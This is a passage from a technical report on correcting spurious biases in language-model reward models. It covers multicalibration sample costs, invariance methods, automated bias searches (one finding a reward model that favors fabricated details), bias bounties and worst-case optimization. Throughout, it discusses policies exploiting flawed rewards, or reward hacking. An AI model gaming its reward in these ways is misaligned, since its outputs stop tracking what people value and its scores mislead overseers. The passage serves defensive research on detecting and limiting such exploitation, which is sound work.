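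The review is stronger evidence that corrections are undertested than that they often fail. A correction counts as a clean success only if no other spurious feature changes at all, which is a stricter standard than most developers need. If answers become better and slightly more confident, few people would call the correction a failure. The twelve papers with improved policies are evidence that corrections can survive optimization, although researchers may be less likely to publish corrections that failed.

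Their measures of true reward may also have missed some damage. For example, a researcher who had used only MMLU in the length-penalty experiment would have seen no harm. The experiment that held neurons at their typical values comes closer to the recommended test, but the researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy, the two features that Lamparth and colleagues consider most likely to change when a developer corrects for length.

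## How much data it takes to correct many features at once

Public datasets mostly contain other models' responses, so a developer who wants a score calibrated on the reference policy's responses will probably have to pay for new judgments. Checking a finished reward model takes far fewer judgments than multicalibrating it, and the number of features has surprisingly little effect on how many either one takes. However, no quantity of ordinary comparisons guarantees that a score will ignore features.

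### Checking a finished reward model

Suppose the reward model predicts each response's chance of beating a random reference response. To check one group for multiaccuracy, a developer samples $n$ responses, asks a judge to compare each with a random reference response, and averages $g(x,y)\,(f(x,y) - W)$. Each term lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$.

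The developer can check every group on the same sample by making the individual chances of failure small enough that they add up to at most $\delta$. That requires

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of groups appears only inside a logarithm. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and yes-or-no features, this gives:

| Groups to check | Number of groups | Judgments |
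|---|---|---|
| 20 features, one at a time (present or absent) | 40 | 5,900 |
| The same, plus all pairs | 800 | 8,300 |
| Combinations of up to four features | 87,440 | 12,100 |
| All combinations of 20 features | 3.5 billion | 20,500 |
| All combinations of 50 features | 7 × 10²³ | 46,900 |

Each of 20 features can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives $3^{20}$ combinations. WebGPT's 19,600 human comparisons would nearly be enough for all of them if the labelers had compared answers with random reference responses.

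As the number of features grows, searching for the worst group becomes an obstacle long before the amount of data does. A program that tests a billion groups per second can check every combination of 20 features in a few seconds, but would need more than 20 million years for 50 features. Shortcuts exist, but finding the worst group is computationally hard in general.

Multiaccuracy requires little data partly because it is a weak guarantee for rare groups. At a tolerance of 0.05, any group with less than 5% of the data passes automatically. If the 20 features are independent and each appears in half of all responses, a group defined by five of them contains only 3% of responses. So only the whole dataset and the 87,440 groups defined by one to four features could fail, out of 3.5 billion groups in total.

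Measuring the average error inside a group that holds 1% of the data takes about 100 times as many judgments overall, because the developer needs the same number from that group alone. That is 590,000 judgments for the 40 single-feature groups and 2 million for all combinations. If a program can detect the feature, the developer can spend less on a few rare groups by generating many responses and paying for judgments only on those that have the feature. Separate samples for hundreds of rare groups would still require many judgments in total.

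Checking the 800 groups for multicalibration, with predictions sorted into ten bands, takes about 13,300 judgments, only about 60% more than the 8,300 needed for multiaccuracy.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, and ten judgments on answers to one prompt provide less information than ten spread over different prompts. It also assumes that the developer settled on the model before collecting the data. A model corrected on a sample will tend to look better on that sample than elsewhere, so it is safest to draw a new sample for each round of correction. The gender classifier of Kim and colleagues needed seven rounds, which would take about 58,000 judgments at 8,300 per round. The general bound allows up to 400 rounds at a tolerance of 0.05, which would take over 3 million.

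The simplest calibration check treats all the data as one group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared reward models' accuracy at each difference in score with the accuracy predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula. Calibration was slightly worse for models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper relies on these results during reinforcement learning only within the range of scores that the check covered, and training tends to push scores beyond that range.

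### Multicalibrating a reward model

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the number of samples needed to learn a multicalibrated model with error $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For ordinary calibration, which doesn't use groups, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of samples by about eight, compared with four for ordinary calibration. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration takes 8,000 samples and ordinary calibration takes 400.

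Theoretical work has greatly reduced the number of samples needed. By the same measure of error, the original 2018 algorithm needed $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples, or 1.3 billion at a tolerance of 0.05, and several later algorithms needed $\varepsilon^{-4}$, or 160,000.

A method that achieves the new rate sorts predictions into $K$ bands. Rounding each prediction to its band adds an error of about $1/K$. Estimating the bands from $n$ samples adds about $\sqrt{K/n}$, because each band gets only part of the data. With $K = 1/\varepsilon$, the rounding error is about $\varepsilon$, and the estimation error falls to about $\varepsilon$ once $n$ reaches $K/\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^{-3}$.

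The proof that no method can do better uses a simple example. In terms of reward models, responses come in $m$ lengths, and the chance of winning rises in steps from each length to the next. At each length, this chance also has a hidden shift of about $1/m$, up or down. Detecting one such shift takes on the order of $m^2$ judgments, just as noticing that a coin lands heads 55% of the time takes hundreds of flips. Detecting all $m$ shifts therefore takes on the order of $m^3$ judgments.

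A model that only had to be calibrated overall could predict the average win rate for everything, without capturing the shifts. The groups in the proof prevent this. Sums of a few groups can approximate any set of the form "the $i$ shortest lengths", and because the staircase only rises, a model with small calibration errors on all the groups must be accurate enough for the shifts to be recovered from its predictions. The argument works with $m$ close to $1/\varepsilon$, which gives the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ bound on the amount of data.

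Adding groups requires little extra data here too, since the best known bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. If the number of groups stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the rate drops to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because a developer can estimate the win rate separately for each pattern of group membership. But 20 overlapping groups can form about a million patterns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this approach then needs less data than the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate only for errors below about one in a million, so it is of little practical use.

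The methods with the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate have the drawback of producing randomized models, which may score the same response differently on different occasions. The deterministic methods the paper lists need $\varepsilon^{-7}$ or more. Whether a deterministic model can match the randomized ones is an open problem.

The amount of data needed depends far more on the number of quantities a model predicts than on the number of groups. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study models that predict several linked quantities, such as the average and variance of a response's ratings. Calibrating predictions of the variance alone may be impossible. If half of all responses always get a rating of 1 and the other half always get 2, the variance is zero within each half but 0.25 overall, so no prediction is calibrated on both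 halves and on the whole. Predicting the average as well separates the two halves.

For $k \ge 2$ such quantities, the required number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$, and a class of groups adds only about $\varepsilon^{-2}\log|\mathcal{G}|$. Lu and colleagues credit earlier work with the same exponent for the averages of several outcomes. At a tolerance of 0.05, two quantities take on the order of 160,000 samples and three take 3.2 million, while all 3.5 billion combinations of 20 features add fewer than 9,000. A developer who replaces one reward with separate, jointly calibrated scores for accuracy, clarity and tone would therefore need far more samples than it takes to check one score on millions of extra groups.

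### The cost after selection

Optimization magnifies any remaining calibration error, by up to a factor of $N$ under best-of-N. To keep the final error within 0.05 on every group (again measured as the group's share times its average error), a developer must first multicalibrate to within $0.05/N$. The worst-case number of samples therefore grows with $N^3$. The table ignores constants and logarithms, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

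| Selection | Tolerance before selection | Samples, worst case | Samples, using root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.0125 | 512,000 | 28,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.0031 | 33 million | 190,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.0008 | 2.1 billion | 1.5 million |

The last column is much lower because the factor of $N$ assumes that all the error is at the top of the score range. If the developer controls the root mean square of the calibration errors instead, the earlier bound lowers the factor for best-of-64 from 64 to 5.7. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that about $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ samples can bring the mean square error below $\varepsilon$. Bringing its square root below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples. This is the same rate as before, but it gives a better guarantee after selection.

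These figures may still be pessimistic. The lower bound covers a learner that has only its samples, whereas a developer starts with a reward model that already predicts many comparisons well. The proof also makes the hidden shifts as hard to find as possible and uses artificial groups that nobody would choose as features. But the hard case needs only one feature and a win rate that rises steadily with it, so developers can't dismiss it as too unusual to matter.

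The short training rounds suggested earlier reduce the number of samples needed more reliably. If the developer trains the policy to produce the responses that best-of-4 selects, and does this for three rounds, the total selection is as strong as best-of-64, since $4^3 = 64$. With recalibration before each round, each round magnifies the remaining error by at most a factor of 4, so the three rounds together take about 1.5 million samples in the worst case, instead of 2.1 billion.

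For comparison, Skywork's original public preference dataset has about 80,000 comparisons, and its 2025 collection, SynPref-40M, has about 40 million, many of them labelled by language models. The worst-case figure for best-of-4 is six times the size of the first dataset, and the figure for best-of-64 is about 50 times the size of the second. The figures based on root-mean-square error look much more achievable. But a developer who needs millions of judgments will probably get most of them from a language model, and the corrected score will reproduce that model's biases.

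For training with a KL penalty, the worst-case guarantee requires more samples than any dataset will ever contain. At $\beta = 0.1$, the density ratio can reach 22,000, and guaranteeing a final error of 0.05 would take nearly $10^{17}$ samples.

### Learning to ignore spurious features

A multicalibrated score can still reward padding. To prevent this, a developer might look for features that predict people's choices in the same way across several environments, which are datasets in which spurious features relate to the label differently. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a method for this, known as IRM, that searches for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. For preference data, the environments could be groups of annotators who like lists to different degrees.

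*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear model, invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With 20 independent spurious features, IRM would need at least 21 environments, even with unlimited data from each.

An example with two features shows why. Suppose lists and confident tone are both spurious, with these strengths of association with winning:

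| Environment | Lists | Confident tone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each feature's strength changes between the first two environments, but the sum of the two features is equally predictive in both (assuming their variances are the same). IRM would accept the sum as invariant without the third environment, where its predictiveness changes. With fewer environments than this, some combination of spurious features always looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that using this combination predicts the training labels better than using only the right features, so the training objective favors the wrong solution.

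Later methods need fewer environments but make more assumptions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) needs only two if the spurious features vary more in one environment than in the other. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other cancels the part due to the genuine features, which is the same in both, and leaves the spurious directions. The version of the method that uses only averages still needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the covariances of the spurious features differ randomly across environments. Its method removes some spurious directions in each round, using new environments each time, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions.

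Those results assume unlimited samples per environment. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees for finite samples in linear regression. They require that whenever a set of variables includes spurious ones, the best predictor based on that set differs between at least two environments. They don't require a fixed number of environments, so two can be enough if they differ in this way, though a developer can't easily check this in advance.

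These guarantees all assume linear models, and a reward model is not linear in its input. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that agrees with the ideal one on almost all of the training data but relies on spurious features in sufficiently different environments. The number of samples needed to tell the two predictors apart could grow exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions. In this setting, IRM offers no real advantage over ordinary training unless the training environments roughly cover everything the model will encounter. A policy optimized against a reward model is likely to produce outputs outside that range.

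A more basic limit is that ordinary (observational) data cannot confirm that a predictor ignores a spurious feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) derives statistical patterns that a predictor must show if changing the feature never changes its output. A predictor can show these patterns without being invariant, which the paper describes as a fundamental restriction of observational data. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proves that showing the patterns does not even limit how far a predictor is from being invariant.

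### How many edited pairs

Edited pairs provide the missing information directly. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction, such as the same bird in front of land and water. They subtract one feature vector from the other in each pair, find the directions in which these differences are largest, and remove those directions before training a classifier. This closely resembles projecting probes out of a reward model, but it comes with a bound on the error that remains when pairs are limited and imperfect. Leaving out constants, the part of the bound that depends on the number of pairs $k$ is

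$$\big(\sqrt{\rho} + \rho\big)\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the feature vectors. The ratio $\rho$ compares the noise in the pairs, meaning accidental changes, with the signal from the spurious feature that the pairs vary least.

For a reward model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors, reducing this quantity to 0.05 takes about 20,000 pairs if $\rho = 0.01$ and 6.6 million if the noise is as strong as the weakest signal. A developer should therefore work on making the edits clean before collecting more of them.

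The number of features affects the required number of pairs through $\rho$. If each pair changes only one of 20 features, each feature changes in a twentieth of the pairs. Its signal is then 20 times weaker on average, and the requirement rises from 20,000 pairs to nearly 700,000. Changing all 20 features at random in every pair would avoid this increase, much as varied ties do in the theory of Moya and colleagues. But a language model that changes 20 features of an answer at once is more likely to change the answer's content too, which adds noise.

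In practice, far fewer pairs can help. Bai and colleagues tested their method on UrbanCars with 256 pairs, fewer than the 512 dimensions of the feature vectors. Some pairs differed only in the background, and the others only in the object beside the car.

| Pairs used | Accuracy, misleading background | Accuracy, misleading object | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
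| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Combining half a set of each kind of pair did better on the worst group than using a full set of either kind, so with a fixed number of pairs it was better to cover both shortcuts. The researchers also needed validation images labeled by background and object to decide how many directions to remove. Mixing the pairs helped less when they chose the settings on validation data weighted toward the training distribution.

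## Features that nobody has listed

Edited pairs correct only for the features that someone thought to edit, and most probes and penalties have the same limitation. Correcting for the listed features can make the unlisted ones more harmful.

### A third bias

The earlier example with two biases can be extended to show this. Keep its invented numbers and add a third spurious feature, also with a weight of 0.6, that nobody has listed. It might be a habit of mentioning that experts disagree. It has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and none with length or quality. With $\beta = 1$, the formulas from Lamparth and colleagues give:

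| Score used for training | Average length | Average confidence | Average of the unlisted feature | Quality at a KL divergence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Both listed weights cut by a third | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.91 |
| Both listed biases removed | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| All three removed | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the original score, the reward for confidence keeps the unlisted feature's average down to $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Removing the two listed biases doubles that average to 0.6 and lowers quality from 0.90 to 0.86. Fully correcting both known biases worked best when they were the only two, but with the unlisted feature present, a mild correction does better.

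The result depends on a correlation that the developer can't measure. If the unlisted feature were uncorrelated with confidence, removing both listed biases would raise quality from 0.82 to 0.86. If the correlation were +0.5, removing them would raise quality from 0.76 to 0.86.

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows the exact weights. Estimating them by regressing the score on length and confidence alone would give 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.6, because the estimates include some of the effect of quality and of the unlisted feature. Subtracting these estimates keeps average length and confidence exactly at their reference levels after training, so every check on the listed features looks perfect, but quality drops to 0.84.

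Comparing scores with independent judgments of quality on the reference policy's responses would reveal the problem without a list of features. In this example, the last column of the table is also the correlation between score and quality on those responses. The comparison would show this correlation falling, but not why.

### Searching a rich class of groups

Multicalibration doesn't require anyone to name the features. A developer can define the class of groups by a type of rule, such as all small decision trees that take a text's embedding as input. The guarantee then covers every group that such a tree can pick out, including groups nobody has named.

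The hard part is finding a group that violates the guarantee. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that achieving multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules, none of which has to fit the labels well. If some rule in the class correlates at least modestly with the labels, the learner must return a rule that also correlates with them, though perhaps more weakly.

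If the developer labels each response with the model's error, $f - W$, then a group with a large average error is a rule that correlates with the labels, so an algorithm that is good at finding such rules is also good at auditing the model. Conversely, if some rule in a class correlates with a set of labels, any predictor that is multicalibrated on that class must capture part of the correlation. A fast method for multicalibration would therefore also be a fast learning algorithm.

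Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Each added feature multiplies the number of possible combinations, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of features. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for a more general kind of calibration, and notes that auditing gets harder as the violations get smaller. Repair removes the large violations first, so the search gets harder in later rounds.

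In an extreme case, an audit can miss an error that affects every response. Suppose responses have 50 independent features, each present half the time. The reward model overrates a response by 0.1 if it has an odd number of features from a hidden set of 20, and underrates it by 0.1 otherwise. Every group defined by requiring some features and forbidding others passes the audit, because the errors cancel within the group or the group is extremely small. Auditing every group defined by having an odd number of features from some set would expose the error, but there are about $10^{15}$ such groups, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one from noisy judgments. Best-of-N would exploit the error immediately, because it selects responses by score alone.

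Real biases are unlikely to be so well hidden. The developer can also edit a response and score it again, which the hardness results don't account for. Changing each of the 50 features once would reveal which 20 affect the score.

### Using a language model to find biases

That kind of editing still requires candidate features, and a language model can propose them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Their procedure works on one topic at a time:

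1. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible.
3. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it.
4. A language model writes variations on the most promising attributes, and the cycle repeats.

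As a check, the researchers first measured seven known formatting preferences. On a broad mix of prompts, bold text raised the reward model's score and lists had no effect. But when users asked for how-to guides, adding a list raised the score by 2.3 points on average. A developer who tested only the broad mix would have missed this preference.

The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new data for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics. The search found it by luck, after a typo in one sampled response led the language model to suggest typographical errors as an attribute. The reward model scored typos lower, but two rounds of variation led to extra spacing, which it scored higher.

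More worryingly, the search found that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favored answers with an uncited quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute they came up with themselves: specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the answers with false details only 16% of the time.

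The method can't find a bias that the judge shares. This matters for sycophancy, because the commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers much more often than people did. The judge can also mistake good behavior for a bias. One of the ten confirmed biases is suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory should talk to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice.

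To see what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences for known features in a reward model. The language model could suggest the right feature even when the planted preference was weak compared with random noise in the scores. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the feature. The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, which is reasonable but far from guaranteed.

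A developer could estimate how many biases remain by running two independent searches. If each finds 10 biases and 5 are the same, the method biologists use to count wildlife gives an estimate of $10 \times 10 / 5 = 20$ in total, 5 of which neither search found. The true total would be higher if both searches tend to miss the same biases, as searches by two similar language models probably would.

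Researchers can also use the biases they discover to repair reward models. *RewardExplainer* identified six potential biases from just 50 response pairs, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these six biases improved their results on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to search for its own failures, again without a list of attributes. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a language model to turn a reward model into a readable scoring rubric, which a person could check for unexpected criteria.

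### Describing the preference data

Developers can also look for biases in the comparisons before they train a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. They had a language model describe each feature, then used a regression to estimate how each one affected people's choices, controlling for the difference in length.

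A trained reward model predicted people's choices better than chance, and these features achieved 67% of that improvement on average over seven datasets. The remaining third could reflect real quality, further biases or both.

On LMArena, a website where users vote between two answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, even though the refused requests were often harmful. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest. Training a reward model on the changed data raised its score on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9%, which is well below chance, to 46.2%, without measurably harming its other abilities. Swapping corrects the labels, which multicalibration can't do.

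In another dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability did 34 points worse, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data could wrongly penalize such responses even when sustainability matters to the prompt. Analyzing the data can reveal this risk, but not what the reward model learned. Movva and colleagues also don't claim that their features cause people's choices.

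The method also can't detect a preference about something that never differs between paired responses. If both responses in every pair express secular values, the data contain no information about how people compare secular and traditional values. But the reward model will still score secular and traditional responses differently when a policy writes them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that they inherit value leanings from the language models they are built on, so some unlisted biases come from outside the preference data.

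### Recovering the genuine factors without a list

A more ambitious approach is to identify what people value and discard everything else. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) models a response as generated by latent variables, hidden factors such as its accuracy or its length. Some are genuine reasons to prefer the response and others are spurious. The paper's first theorem requires a measurable stand-in for the spurious factors, such as word count. The second uses differences between labelers instead.

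Suppose one labeler's judgments depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, so they share only factors 3 and 4. The theorem gives conditions under which a model can recover the information in the shared factors, although not necessarily each factor separately. The shared factors are exactly the genuine ones only if every labeler uses every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences every labeler.

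Both conditions are doubtful for text. A labeler who can't check code may ignore whether it works, and correctness would then not count as a shared factor. Spurious factors are a bigger problem, because each one needs at least one labeler who ignores it completely. Movva and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about lists more than about any other feature in one dataset, and estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. This disagreement doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because people who like lists and people who dislike them both use the feature. Lists count as genuine unless some labeler is indifferent to them.

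Adding labelers makes it less likely that a spurious feature influences all of them, but more likely that at least one ignores a genuine factor. If each labeler has a 90% chance of being influenced by a spurious feature, the chance that it influences all of them is 35% with 10 labelers and almost zero with 100. But if each labeler has a 1% chance of ignoring a genuine factor, the chance that at least one of 100 labelers ignores it is 63%.

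The theorem also assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of the latent variables and that these weights vary enough across labelers. It treats the rewards as observed with some noise, whereas preference data contain only choices. If all the assumptions hold, the method removes every spurious factor at once, listed or not. If they fail, the developer may not be able to tell from the result. The experiments test only the version with a known stand-in, so there is no direct evidence yet that the version without one works on text.

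### Rewarding outsiders for finding failures

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes letting the public search for a model's failures. A participant submits a group of inputs on which the model does badly, together with another model that does better on that group. Requiring the better model rules out groups that are simply hard to predict. For a reward model, a submission might be a program that detects answers with invented quotations and a rule that lowers their scores.

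The organizer tests each submission on held-out data and accepts it if the improvement on its group, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is large enough. From then on, the new model handles inputs in that group and the old one handles the rest. Groups can overlap, so a repair might undo part of an earlier one. The full method sends inputs back to an earlier version of the model when necessary, so that the error on a previously repaired group never rises by more than a small statistical margin.

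Every accepted repair lowers the average error over all the data by at least $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. As with the multicalibration algorithm, this limits the number of repairs, here to $2/\varepsilon$, or 40 at a tolerance of 0.05. If a large and motivated crowd can't find another improvement, that is meaningful evidence against remaining flaws, though the model may still have some that no participant could demonstrate.

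Participants learn something about the held-out data each time the organizer accepts or rejects a submission, so these data must be extensive. The paper's bound for $U$ submissions and a failure probability of $\delta$ is

$$n \ge \frac{65\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is about 5.5 million examples for a thousand submissions and 9.1 million for a million. Adding noise to the test results would reduce these figures by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants. Once the data exist, an organizer can therefore allow many more participants, but collecting enough human judgments would be expensive.

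*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of existing programs, describes concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results.

The main limitation that Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge is that a bounty can find only failures visible in the data already collected. If someone discovered the preference for triple spaces, their submission would be rejected however large the error on responses containing them, because almost no ordinary responses do.

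### Fewer failures, but subtler ones

The bounty and the multicalibration algorithm both converge because the data stay fixed while the error falls. Training a policy on the repaired score changes the responses, and groups that were too rare to count may become common. The developer then has to collect new data. The error on the new data may be high again, and the count of repairs toward the limit restarts at zero. No theorem described here shows that this cycle of repair and training ends.

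AISI asks whether models trained through a similar cycle of fixes would develop increasingly complex reward hacks, and suggests studying this with deliberately flawed benchmarks.

Repairing the biases that are easiest to find would make the remaining failures subtler, even if optimization created no new ones. Suppose a reward model has 10 obvious biases, each with an 80% chance of being found in any round, and 10 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. If every bias found is fully repaired, an average of about 0.1 obvious and 7.3 subtle biases remain after three rounds. The total has fallen by almost two-thirds, but nearly all the remaining biases are subtle. Whether the policy ends up better depends on how strongly it exploits them, and it may do so more strongly than before, as in the example with the unlisted feature.

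In practice, the cycle is far from finished. Despite years of work on long-known biases, Fein and colleagues still found them in strong reward models, along with new ones. This doesn't prove that the published corrections fail, since developers may not have used them.

### Planning for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy reward has some correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the reference policy's responses. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. This worst case covers every spurious feature, known or unknown, so they don't need to search for biases.

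Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $m$ be the new policy's average proxy reward. The improvement in true reward is then at least

$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2},$$

where $\chi^2$, the average squared density ratio minus 1, measures how far the policy has moved. The first term is the improvement to expect if the true reward follows the proxy as closely as the correlation suggests. The second assumes that every other change in the responses does as much harm as the correlation allows.

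Liu and colleagues train policies to maximize this bound, but the formula also applies to best-of-N. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, it gives these improvements, in standard deviations of the true reward:

| Selection | Expected with $\rho = 0.9$ if other changes do no harm | Guaranteed with $\rho = 0.9$ | Guaranteed with $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.93 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
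| Best-of-16 | 1.59 | 0.70 | −1.16 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.11 | −0.10 | −3.71 |

In the example with the unlisted feature, the original score has a correlation of 0.9. At that level, best-of-16 is certain to improve true reward whatever the biases are, but best-of-64 is not. At a correlation of 0.4, even best-of-4 could do slight harm. The guarantee is therefore useful for good reward models under mild optimization. It also gives developers a reason to correct biases when doing so raises the correlation, because the guarantee then holds under stronger optimization.

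Estimating the correlation, a single number, is much easier than listing every bias. But the estimate requires trustworthy judgments of the reference policy's responses, and setting $\rho$ too high invalidates the guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result.

Tests of the method covered five settings, including traffic control and a language-model task. The language-model task used a reward based on a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy and one based on an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The method achieved a better worst-case result than either combining several reward models or using an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy. In the language-model task, any bias that the two language models share would count as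 true quality.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases. It did best on rewards made from those features. Its performance declined when the evaluation included features missing from training, while the performance of the version that doesn't use a feature list hardly changed.

The formula heavily penalizes responses that the reference policy rarely writes. If a new policy gives a response half the time and the reference policy gives it once in a million times, $\chi^2$ is at least 250,000, and no realistic score can make up for the penalty. This would stop a policy from adopting triple spaces or some other oddity that nobody had thought to test, but it would also block a much better way of answering that the reference policy almost never uses.
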